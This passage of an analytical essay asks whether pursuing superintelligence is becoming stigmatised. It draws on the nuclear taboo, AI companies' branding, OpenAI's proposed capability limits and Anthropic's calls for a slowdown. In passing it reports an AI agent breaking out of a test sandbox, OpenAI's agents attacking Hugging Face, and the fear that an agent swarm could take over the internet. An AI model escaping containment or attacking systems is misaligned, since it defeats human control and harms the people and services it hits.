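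Public language about nuclear weapons became more restrained during the Berlin crisis of 1959. A reporter asked whether the United States would use nuclear war if necessary to defend the free part of the city. Eisenhower, who had compared the weapons to a bullet four years earlier, answered, "Well, I don't know how you could free anything with nuclear weapons," according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. Senior officials under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson went further in rejecting their use. Dean Rusk, secretary of state to both presidents, later wrote that if the United States had used the weapons, "we would have worn the mark of Cain" for generations.

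For most of the decade, then, officials' public statements were a less accurate guide to the taboo than their private ones. Their actions were also informative, because the United States had opportunities to use nuclear weapons in the wars in Korea and Indochina and in the Taiwan Strait crises, and refrained each time.

### A restraint that did not last

Early disapproval does not always become a taboo. The first Hague rules on war prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns and required commanders to do what they could to warn the authorities beforehand, but governments never settled what "undefended" meant. *Bombing Dual-Use Targets* reports that by the second Hague conference, in 1907, Germany, France and Italy had developed air forces, and opposition to further limits on bombing from the air had grown considerably.

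The restraint collapsed during the Second World War. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, cites a count of 60,595 civilians killed in Britain by bombing, rockets and long-range guns, and the other side's losses were far larger. Tannenwald puts the deaths from one American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 at between 80,000 and 100,000. By that summer most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of what they were already doing, and Truman publicly threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". Nine years later Dulles cited the bombing of German cities to argue against restraint with atomic weapons, which he said were only a more destructive version of something familiar.

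By contrast, armies used poison gas heavily in the First World War but did not return to it as a weapon of battle in the Second. In a June 1945 report, a group of atomic scientists hoped public opinion would rule out the bomb in the same way. After Hiroshima, some American officials feared that it would. As news of deaths from radiation reached the United States, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, worked to minimise the evidence of radiation sickness. Tannenwald thinks they worried that people might class the bomb with gas. In 1945 nobody could have known which of these two precedents nuclear weapons would follow. Tannenwald also thinks chance played a part, and that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all.

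### How far open talk should move an estimate

Leaders spoke openly about both bombing cities and using nuclear weapons, but the restraint against bombing cities broke down, while a taboo formed against using nuclear weapons. How much open talk should count as evidence depends on how common it is when a restraint breaks down and when a taboo forms. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, can show this.

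Suppose that, of 100 alarming new practices, 30 later become taboo and 70 never do. In this example, leaders talk openly early on about 80 percent of the practices that become taboo and 90 percent of those that don't.

| | Leaders talk openly | Leaders keep quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo forms later | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Taboo never forms | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| All practices | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Without other information about a practice, the estimated chance that a taboo will form is 30 percent. If leaders talk openly about the practice, only the 87 cases in the first column are relevant. A taboo later forms in 24 of them, or about 28 percent, so open talk barely changes the estimate. Silence would change it much more, because a taboo forms in 6 of the 13 quiet cases, or 46 percent.

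Officials' private complaints about public disapproval might be even more informative. If a taboo forms in 30 of 100 cases, and officials complain privately in 60 percent of those cases and 20 percent of the others, there would be complaints in 18 cases where a taboo forms and 14 where it doesn't. Finding such complaints would therefore raise the estimated chance of a taboo from 30 percent to 56 percent.

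The result depends on how much more often open talk occurs when no taboo forms than when one does. If open talk preceded only 40 percent of the taboos that form, hearing it would lower the estimated chance of a taboo from 30 percent to 16, and people who cite such talk today as evidence against a stigma would have a reasonable argument. Nobody has collected enough cases to know the real rates. Nuclear weapons show that leaders can talk boldly before a taboo forms, but a single case can't show how often they do. Ten bold statements from the same campaign also add little evidence beyond the first.

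### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear taboo forbids using the weapons, whereas the argument over superintelligence is mostly about building it. Open talk about building nuclear weapons predicted events very well. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had directed work to continue on "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". The United States tested one within three years and built an immense arsenal while the taboo on use was growing. A company that announces it is building superintelligence is more like Truman in January 1950, who was talking about building a weapon, than Eisenhower in March 1955, who was talking about using one.

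Stigma eventually reached the making of some nuclear weapons. In 1977 and 1978, protesters in America and Europe opposed the neutron bomb, a small warhead with less blast and more radiation, largely because they thought it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable. President Jimmy Carter deferred its production. But by then the taboo on using nuclear weapons was strong, and more than thirty years had passed since Hiroshima.

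Only the president could order the use of an American nuclear weapon, which is also different from the situation with superintelligence. Truman had put the bombs under a civilian commission and kept that authority for himself, so disapproval had to restrain only the president, who needed allies and votes. Several private companies are pursuing superintelligence, and if disapproval stops all but one of them, that one can still build it. Their executives have reasons to talk boldly, such as attracting investors, so their bold talk is no better evidence about shame than Dulles's threats to China were. The best evidence from the 1950s is the minutes of secret meetings, but companies have no general duty to publish their internal discussions decades later, so similar records won't regularly become available.

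Finally, people had seen what an atomic bomb does. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki immediately killed more than 100,000 people, by the estimates Tannenwald cites. On 10 August 1945, after receiving reports and photographs from Japan, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Later presidents had the weapons ready and chose not to use them. Nobody has yet been able to build superintelligence, so its absence doesn't show that anyone has chosen to hold back.

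## Company declarations and the labels "safe", "personal" and "humanist"

Several companies pursuing superintelligence have attached an adjective such as "safe" or "personal" to the term, which sets their version apart from everyone else's. This is roughly the reverse of what Dulles wanted, which was for people to treat atomic bombs as ordinary bombs.

A company can use such an adjective to defend itself or simply to describe its product. Cosmetics companies print "cruelty-free" on bottles because customers know that some companies test on animals, and many dislike it. Companies that first sold "personal" computers were describing a machine for one person, not responding to disapproval of mainframes. If companies qualify the word "superintelligence" because they feel accused, disapproval already has some force, but the adjectives are much weaker evidence of this if companies only want to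 stand out from competitors.

### "Safe" and the quarrel at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They described safe superintelligence in a founding text as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024).

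The word "safe" places few limits on the machine itself. The founders set no ceiling on its abilities and planned to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem". Their restrictions concerned how they would run the company. They would avoid "management overhead or product cycles" and keep their safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.

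They meant OpenAI, though they did not name it. Sutskever had left the company a month earlier, as had Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling superintelligence with him. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike's public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The label "safe" therefore followed criticism, but the criticism came from insiders and concerned one employer's priorities, and Sutskever was more a critic than a target.

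SSI's founders gave up product revenue, which left the company dependent on its investors' money. But they didn't name a test that a system would have to pass or an outsider to judge it.

### Altman's "glorious future" and "gentle" singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first used "superintelligence" without a qualifying adjective. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". "We are here for the glorious future," he added. Time pointed out that he had recently played down AGI, predicting that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Having told investors and recruits to expect less from AGI, OpenAI had a reason to offer them a bigger goal.

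By June 2025 the tone was softer. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." The singularity is an old name for the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow, and "gentle" means without upheaval. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. His plan was to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI reliably acts on what people collectively want in the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He criticised no other laboratory, but his example of badly aligned AI was the social media feed, which is central to Meta's business.

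*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the economics newsletter fasterplease, treated Altman's title as part of an effort to persuade people that the change would be manageable. On that reading, Altman was responding to a fear of upheaval, which is different from contempt for those who cause it.

The essay also did not commit OpenAI to anything. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Altman had published it on his personal blog rather than the company's website. He had made large predictions there before and then appeared to tone them down. In January 2025, for example, he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and later that month complained that online hype was out of control.

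### "Personal" and the accusation against rivals

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter of 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring personal superintelligence to everyone. He did not define the term. His examples include help with being a better friend, and glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. These describe an excellent assistant more than a superintelligence.

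The label "personal" rules out central control. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with "others in the industry" who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". TechYes connected the remark with Altman, who has said that AI could replace many jobs and lead to a form of universal basic income. But seven weeks before Zuckerberg's remark, Altman had written that superintelligence should not be "too concentrated with any person, company, or country" and would be "extremely personalized". The two men were promising much the same thing, though the label made their promises look more different than they were.

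The letter appeared on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, during an expensive recruiting drive. TechYes suggested that Zuckerberg might be appealing to researchers who choose an employer partly for its goals. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Zuckerberg had adopted the word "superintelligence" to launch his own brand on top of it.

Zuckerberg weakened Meta's promises to give its models away, which casts some doubt on whether "personal" expressed a firm belief in spreading power. In 2024 he called open-source AI "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

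In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the theme in a 6,542-word letter, *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" and none of "advertising", the business that pays for the work. This time Zuckerberg responded to critics' fears about jobs, surveillance, misuse and loss of control. He argued that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, and safety has to come from a balance of power. As an example, he said the courts would become unfair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one.

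With this argument, Zuckerberg was trying to make his more cautious competitors look like the offenders, as proud states in Adler-Nissen's account sometimes do with their accusers. His "most dangerous scenario" is one in which a laboratory trains powerful models and keeps them to itself, however responsible its reasons. Fortune (2026) quoted his warning that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so their success would favour large institutions over individuals. He also opposed any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month.

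PPC Land pointed out that Zuckerberg skipped the most likely case, in which everyone has some access but a few have far more. A balance of power also protects nobody if the systems do not obey their users. He answers that the alignment problem will have been solved once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, but people can scrutinise only the behaviour they notice.

The second letter makes some promises that outsiders can check. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review each release against them. Meta will offer a private mode that even its own staff cannot see into, and will release some open-source models "soon". The board's new power is the most relevant to superintelligence, but Zuckerberg controls the company and can replace its directors. He also promised that a "significant majority" of computing power would go to people's own goals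 rather than to AI that improves itself, but he gave no figure, and none of these promises would stop Meta from building superintelligence.

### "Humanist"

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He described this as AI that works for people within set limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, in contrast to an unbounded system that acts largely on its own. The label places more limits on the system itself than "safe" or "personal" does. A system that only diagnosed disease would not be superintelligence in the usual sense, however far it surpassed doctors. Suleyman was implicitly criticising anyone racing to build a general and autonomous system, including Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

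His announcement came about two weeks after the *Statement on Superintelligence* and may have been a response to critics. But Microsoft also had a commercial reason to introduce its own brand that month, because a new contract with OpenAI had just freed it to pursue AGI on its own. The label described the company's intent but set no measured limit and gave no outsider the power to enforce one.

### How OpenAI came to ask for limits

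OpenAI's leaders were writing about how to govern superintelligence before any of these labels appeared. In 2023 Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, warned of systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". The Decoder reported that they wanted the public to set the limits democratically, and that they defended building superintelligence despite the risks. They also asked that technology far below that level not face similar standards, which would have exempted most of the products they were selling.

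After a bolder 2025, OpenAI hardly used the word "superintelligence" in two of its main statements in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, uses it once, to describe a future Altman rejects, in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI would instead put "truly general AI" in people's hands. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plan without using the word.

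Their plan was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", borrowing Meta's word "personal". They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which reads like a reply to Zuckerberg's charge. Yet one of their three main goals was an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI had softened its language without scaling back its work. This would fit an attempt to head off a stigma, but a company worried about losing customers to Meta might have written the same plan.

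Altman and Pachocki also endorsed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. By August, Altman had said on a podcast that he worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* linked this remark to Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic. In early November, Altman said again that people must stay in control of superintelligence, as reported in Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*.

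On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman turned the theme into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These "evolving" limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

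Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They ranked one outcome below another without giving up on building superintelligence or the hope of doing it well. Even so, this is a real concession from the head of a company that had recently put superintelligence before everything else, since it means accepting that under some conditions nobody should build it.

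They added, "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." That has the form of a norm, but it forbids losing control of superintelligence, whereas the campaigners want to forbid building it. In Bloomfield's terms, Altman and Brockman could be competitor entrepreneurs promoting a milder norm, or creative resisters using that norm to block the stricter one.

It is hard to tell which, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that did not (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed an agreement among laboratories, not a law, and named no government overseer. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.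 In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) wished someone could do something about the pace of AI progress.

Landymore's joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already stopped once. In September, as Constantin recounted, the company paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. Hours before their statement appeared, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

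### A yardstick for the limits

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal came from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word fragment. Researchers then test it on text it wasn't trained on and record the probability it gave to each fragment that came next. If that probability were always one half, the perplexity would be 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely fragments. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss.

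OpenAI has measured this privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used its own unpublished code as the test. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

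The numbers alone do not show how much changed between those two points. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the pursuit of superintelligence, as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A laboratory that wanted to stop just short of a dangerous ability would therefore not know which score to choose.

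Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw problems with using it as a limit. Each laboratory tests on its own code, so the scores can't be compared. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for high-scoring answers. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If laboratories capped only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. A model trained for high scores can learn to get them in ways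 its developers didn't want.

OpenAI's history supports the objection. thezvi noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with similar losses, so a cap set at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Changes in how the models split words into fragments may distort that comparison. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about 52 percent as fast as it does at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading laboratories, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would shift their spending to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

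Kaplan also proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, which neither OpenAI text had suggested. Pachocki went further than his employer's "evolving limits" when he told MIT Technology Review in December, "We must establish a stopping point."

OpenAI published figures that laboratories normally keep secret, and twelve days later Anthropic did the same, describing this as responding in kind. In between, thezvi had called on Anthropic to follow, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic did. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread this way, through praise for those who comply and pressure on those who don't. But the norm in this case concerns disclosure, and neither company treated the pursuit of superintelligence as shameful.

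### Defence, competition or belief

A company might make such a declaration to defend itself against stigma, to compete for staff and customers, or because it believes what it says. A defensive declaration should follow criticism and respond to it. A competitive one should single out a rival and appear when the company is hiring or raising money. If the company is sincere, it should stand by the declaration even when doing so hurts its business.

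| Declaration | What had just happened | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe", June 2024 | Staff left OpenAI, some complaining about safety | Early revenue from products |
| "Gentle", June 2025 | No single event, though the public was uneasy | Nothing |
| "Personal", July 2025 | Meta was recruiting, and reported results that day | Nothing |
| "Humanist", November 2025 | Campaigners called for a ban, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI changed | Nothing measurable |
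| "Evolving limits", November 2026 | An agent escaped, and members of Congress proposed a ban | Secrecy about its scores, and time lost in the September pause |

Competition best explains the labels "safe" and "personal". Companies were already using both against rivals before the organised campaign for a ban began in October 2025. They might have foreseen the campaign and chosen the labels as a defence, but if a label counts as a defence whether it comes before or after the criticism, its timing can't be used to test that explanation.

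The competitive and defensive uses of these labels also overlap. "Cruelty-free" sells because customers mind cruelty, and "safe" would attract few researchers if none of them worried about danger. SSI's name is therefore evidence of unease among the people it hoped to hire, even if its founders never felt accused. "Personal" is weaker evidence, because people may want their own superintelligence just as they wanted their own computer. But Zuckerberg also told the public that his rivals would put humanity on a dole. A reader who believed what each company implied about the others would trust none of them, so companies that compete in this way may help create the stigma they want to avoid.

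The November statement looks most like a defence against critics. It followed a security failure and a bill in Congress, addressed the critics' main fear, and proposed a milder rule than theirs. It could plausibly also be sincere, since Altman and Brockman were making similar arguments in 2023, when no such bill existed, and OpenAI gave something up by pausing in September. But a company might pause after an escape just to repair its security, whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence. Even if the statement was sincere, it doesn't imply shame, because people who fear superintelligence can be proud of trying to build it carefully.

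Internal messages from the weeks before each declaration would help, as the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings did, especially if they showed executives discussing how the word "superintelligence" sounded to the public. Comparing what companies tell the public with what they tell investors would also help, since a company that uses a label only to calm critics should use it less with investors who want growth. The clearest test would be whether a company keeps to a published limit. If OpenAI published a numerical limit, reached it before its safeguards were ready and stopped while a rival went on, competition would be a poor explanation.

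## The argument that someone worse will build it first

OpenAI's leaders complained that pausing put them behind their competitors. Many builders also argue that a careful company has to keep going because a worse one would otherwise get there first. This sounds like an excuse, though someone who sees nothing wrong with building superintelligence and simply doesn't want to lose could say the same thing. People usually make excuses for things they think are wrong. If company heads are excusing themselves, they have conceded that building superintelligence is wrong without a special reason, and a norm against it may be closer than their bold talk suggests.

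### How an excuse can confirm a rule

International judges faced a similar problem in 1986, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua accused it of using force illegally. The United States claimed an exception to the ban on force instead of challenging the ban itself, arguing that it was helping to defend other countries against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reasoned that when a state appears to break a recognised rule but appeals to an exception within it, the effect "is to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails.

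American officials had also explained interventions abroad by citing a country's ideology or the size of its arsenal. The court treated these reasons as statements of policy, because the officials were not claiming that the law allowed intervention on such grounds. It also noted that a state can invoke a new exception, which may change the rule if other states come to share it.

This reasoning starts from a rule that states already recognise. To establish that rule, the court looked for shared belief in it and for conduct that mostly followed it. No such rule forbids building superintelligence, so a company's excuse for building it can't confirm one. Finnemore and Sikkink go further, claiming that justifications can reveal a norm that is still emerging, as with American justifications for land mines in Korea. Their claim could apply to superintelligence, but it is also easier to get wrong.

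People justify many things that nobody considers wrong. A woman who leaves a bank to open a bakery explains the risk to her parents, and a company that builds a new headquarters explains the cost to its shareholders. A mayor who closes a street to cars has to answer angry drivers, most of whom think the decision is foolish rather than immoral. Building superintelligence is risky, expensive and unpopular, so its builders would have to explain themselves even if no one thought it immoral.

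A better test is what the speaker would do if the special circumstance went away. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, so fear of a German bomb can't have been their only reason for working on it.

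### Rivals, inevitability and leadership

Company heads and officials have given three main reasons for building superintelligence: a rival would do harm with it, its arrival is inevitable, and it is good and they should lead. Only the first two resemble excuses.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg warned about rival companies, writing that others in the industry would leave humanity on a dole. The rivals Amodei warns about are usually governments. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He was writing about AI in general, not only superintelligence.

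Anthropic had put a version of this argument into its own rules that February. It had pledged to hold back potentially dangerous AI, but Dawn reported that it would no longer do so if rivals were close to matching its capabilities. This is the nearest any company has come to the kind of exception the court described, because Anthropic still treated holding back as the proper course and specified when it would not do so. But Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months counts as close, the exception almost always applies, and the pledge would not restrain any laboratory if all of them adopted the same exception.

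The appeal to inevitability is less common. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He added that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without saying who was handing it over. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to such claims by arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei partly agrees. In November he wrote that people's choices determine the size of the risk, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He seems to think that people can choose how to build AI but can't stop everyone from building it.

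Altman more often argues that superintelligence is good and that his company should lead, which treats building it as something that needs no excuse. He said in January 2025 that he was "here for the glorious future", and in November 2026 he still thought it imperative to build smarter AI. The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024 is harder to classify, because a government may want AGI first out of fear of China or out of ambition.

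Most speakers mix their reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility is an excuse for continuing, but if stopping is undesirable, continuing needs no excuse. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. The last two would remain even if there were no authoritarian states. He does write that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but that promise depends on whether AI can be made safe, not on what rivals do. Judged by what he would do without authoritarian rivals, Amodei has not conceded that building AI is wrong.

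### The call for a slowdown

During 2026, some leading AI companies began using the argument about rivals to call for rules that would bind everyone. In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It did not propose to pause alone, which it said would only change who leads the field, Quartz (2026) reported. That same week, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

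In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They too said that no laboratory could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

Amodei went further in his September essay, saying that the slowdown should begin. One reason was his belief that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because studying such weak models for clues about alignment was like studying human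 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps, which laboratories and governments could take in any order. Laboratories would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some such agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine.

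In November Amodei turned the plan into proposals for binding law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If a model was much more capable than earlier ones, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei warned that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Stanton thought a law would be more likely once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

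Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he considered it "very substantial" in such a close race.

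The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected the waiting periods to have a larger effect, with full automation of AI research coming about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, and about two months later under a legal wait of 60 to 90 days.

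### A new argument or the old excuse?

Amodei now relies less on the claim that a company can't slow down alone. In June Anthropic warned that pausing alone would just give someone else the lead, but in November it accepted a unilateral delay. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. His request for a law also counts in his favour, because someone who says that only his rivals keep him from doing the right thing should want them restrained.

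But the law he wants would mainly control how fast and how carefully companies build. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and a company could follow all his principles and still build superintelligence. The new argument excuses building AI faster than is safe, whereas the earlier one excused building it at all. The conduct he called "reckless" was building AI too fast, so if a norm is emerging from these essays, it is about speed.

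Asking for a law may also require little sacrifice from Anthropic. Karpf pointed out in September that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and rules that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve its lead. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If laws come that slowly, a company can keep building for a long time while it waits for one. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Altman and Amodei were calling for a slower pace while advancing their own technology.

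Lifland's position would fit the Nicaragua principle better. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have it resume work only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The court's judgment limits self-defence in a similar way, since a country can claim it only in response to an armed attack.

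### What game theory explains

Company heads could reply that they are describing ordinary incentives, not admitting anything. Axios called the laboratories' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two firms each decide whether to build superintelligence. The table shows how well firm A does, in invented units that cover both profit and safety. In the simplest case, firm B faces the same numbers.

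| Firm A's choice | If firm B holds back | If firm B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Build, with no disgrace | 8 | 4 |
| Build, when disgrace costs 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Build, when disgrace costs 5 | 3 | −1 |

If building brings no disgrace, firm A does better by building, whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. This can happen without either firm believing that building is wrong. Similarly, when people in the front rows of a stadium stand up, those behind them stand too, and nobody feels guilty about it, even though they might all prefer to sit.

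A promise to hold back would not last, because each firm could gain 2 by breaking it. Both firms therefore have a selfish reason to want a law with penalties. Amodei's request for binding rules is consistent with moral concern, but the table shows that a company without any could make the same request.

Suppose building brings disgrace that lowers a firm's payoff by 3 units, perhaps because recruits and investors stay away. A then does better to match whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back and 5 by building, and if B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Each firm would stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped, so reliable inspections might be enough to stop both. If disgrace lowers the payoff by 5 units, A does better to hold back whatever B does.

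Those results depend on both firms suffering the disgrace. If the stigma exists only in A's country, B builds regardless of what A does. A disgrace of 3 is then too small to stop A, so both firms still build. A disgrace of 5 makes A hold back and leaves B to build alone, which is the outcome Amodei fears from authoritarian states.

The table includes only the two firms, although other people would bear much of the danger. It also treats the firms as interchangeable, whereas the argument about someone worse depends on one builder being better than another. Competitors make that moral claim about each other. The argument also holds only if it matters who builds superintelligence. If no one could control it, as Browne fears, A would gain nothing by building it before B.

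Reputation already affects these companies in a small way. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors. So far, these recruits are rewarding one builder over another. Anthropic would be hurt too if recruits began turning down every company that was pursuing superintelligence.

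## What researcher pay and investor valuations reveal

If recruits and investors thought building superintelligence was shameful, the companies building it would have to pay more for staff and sell their shares for less. But investors have paid billions of dollars for shares in companies with nothing to sell, which is evidence against a stigma. Meta, which is also pursuing superintelligence, reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Those offers are harder to interpret, because employers pay extra both for rare skills and for work that people are ashamed of. Studies of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies give a rough idea of how large the effects of stigma usually are.

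### How stigma changes share prices

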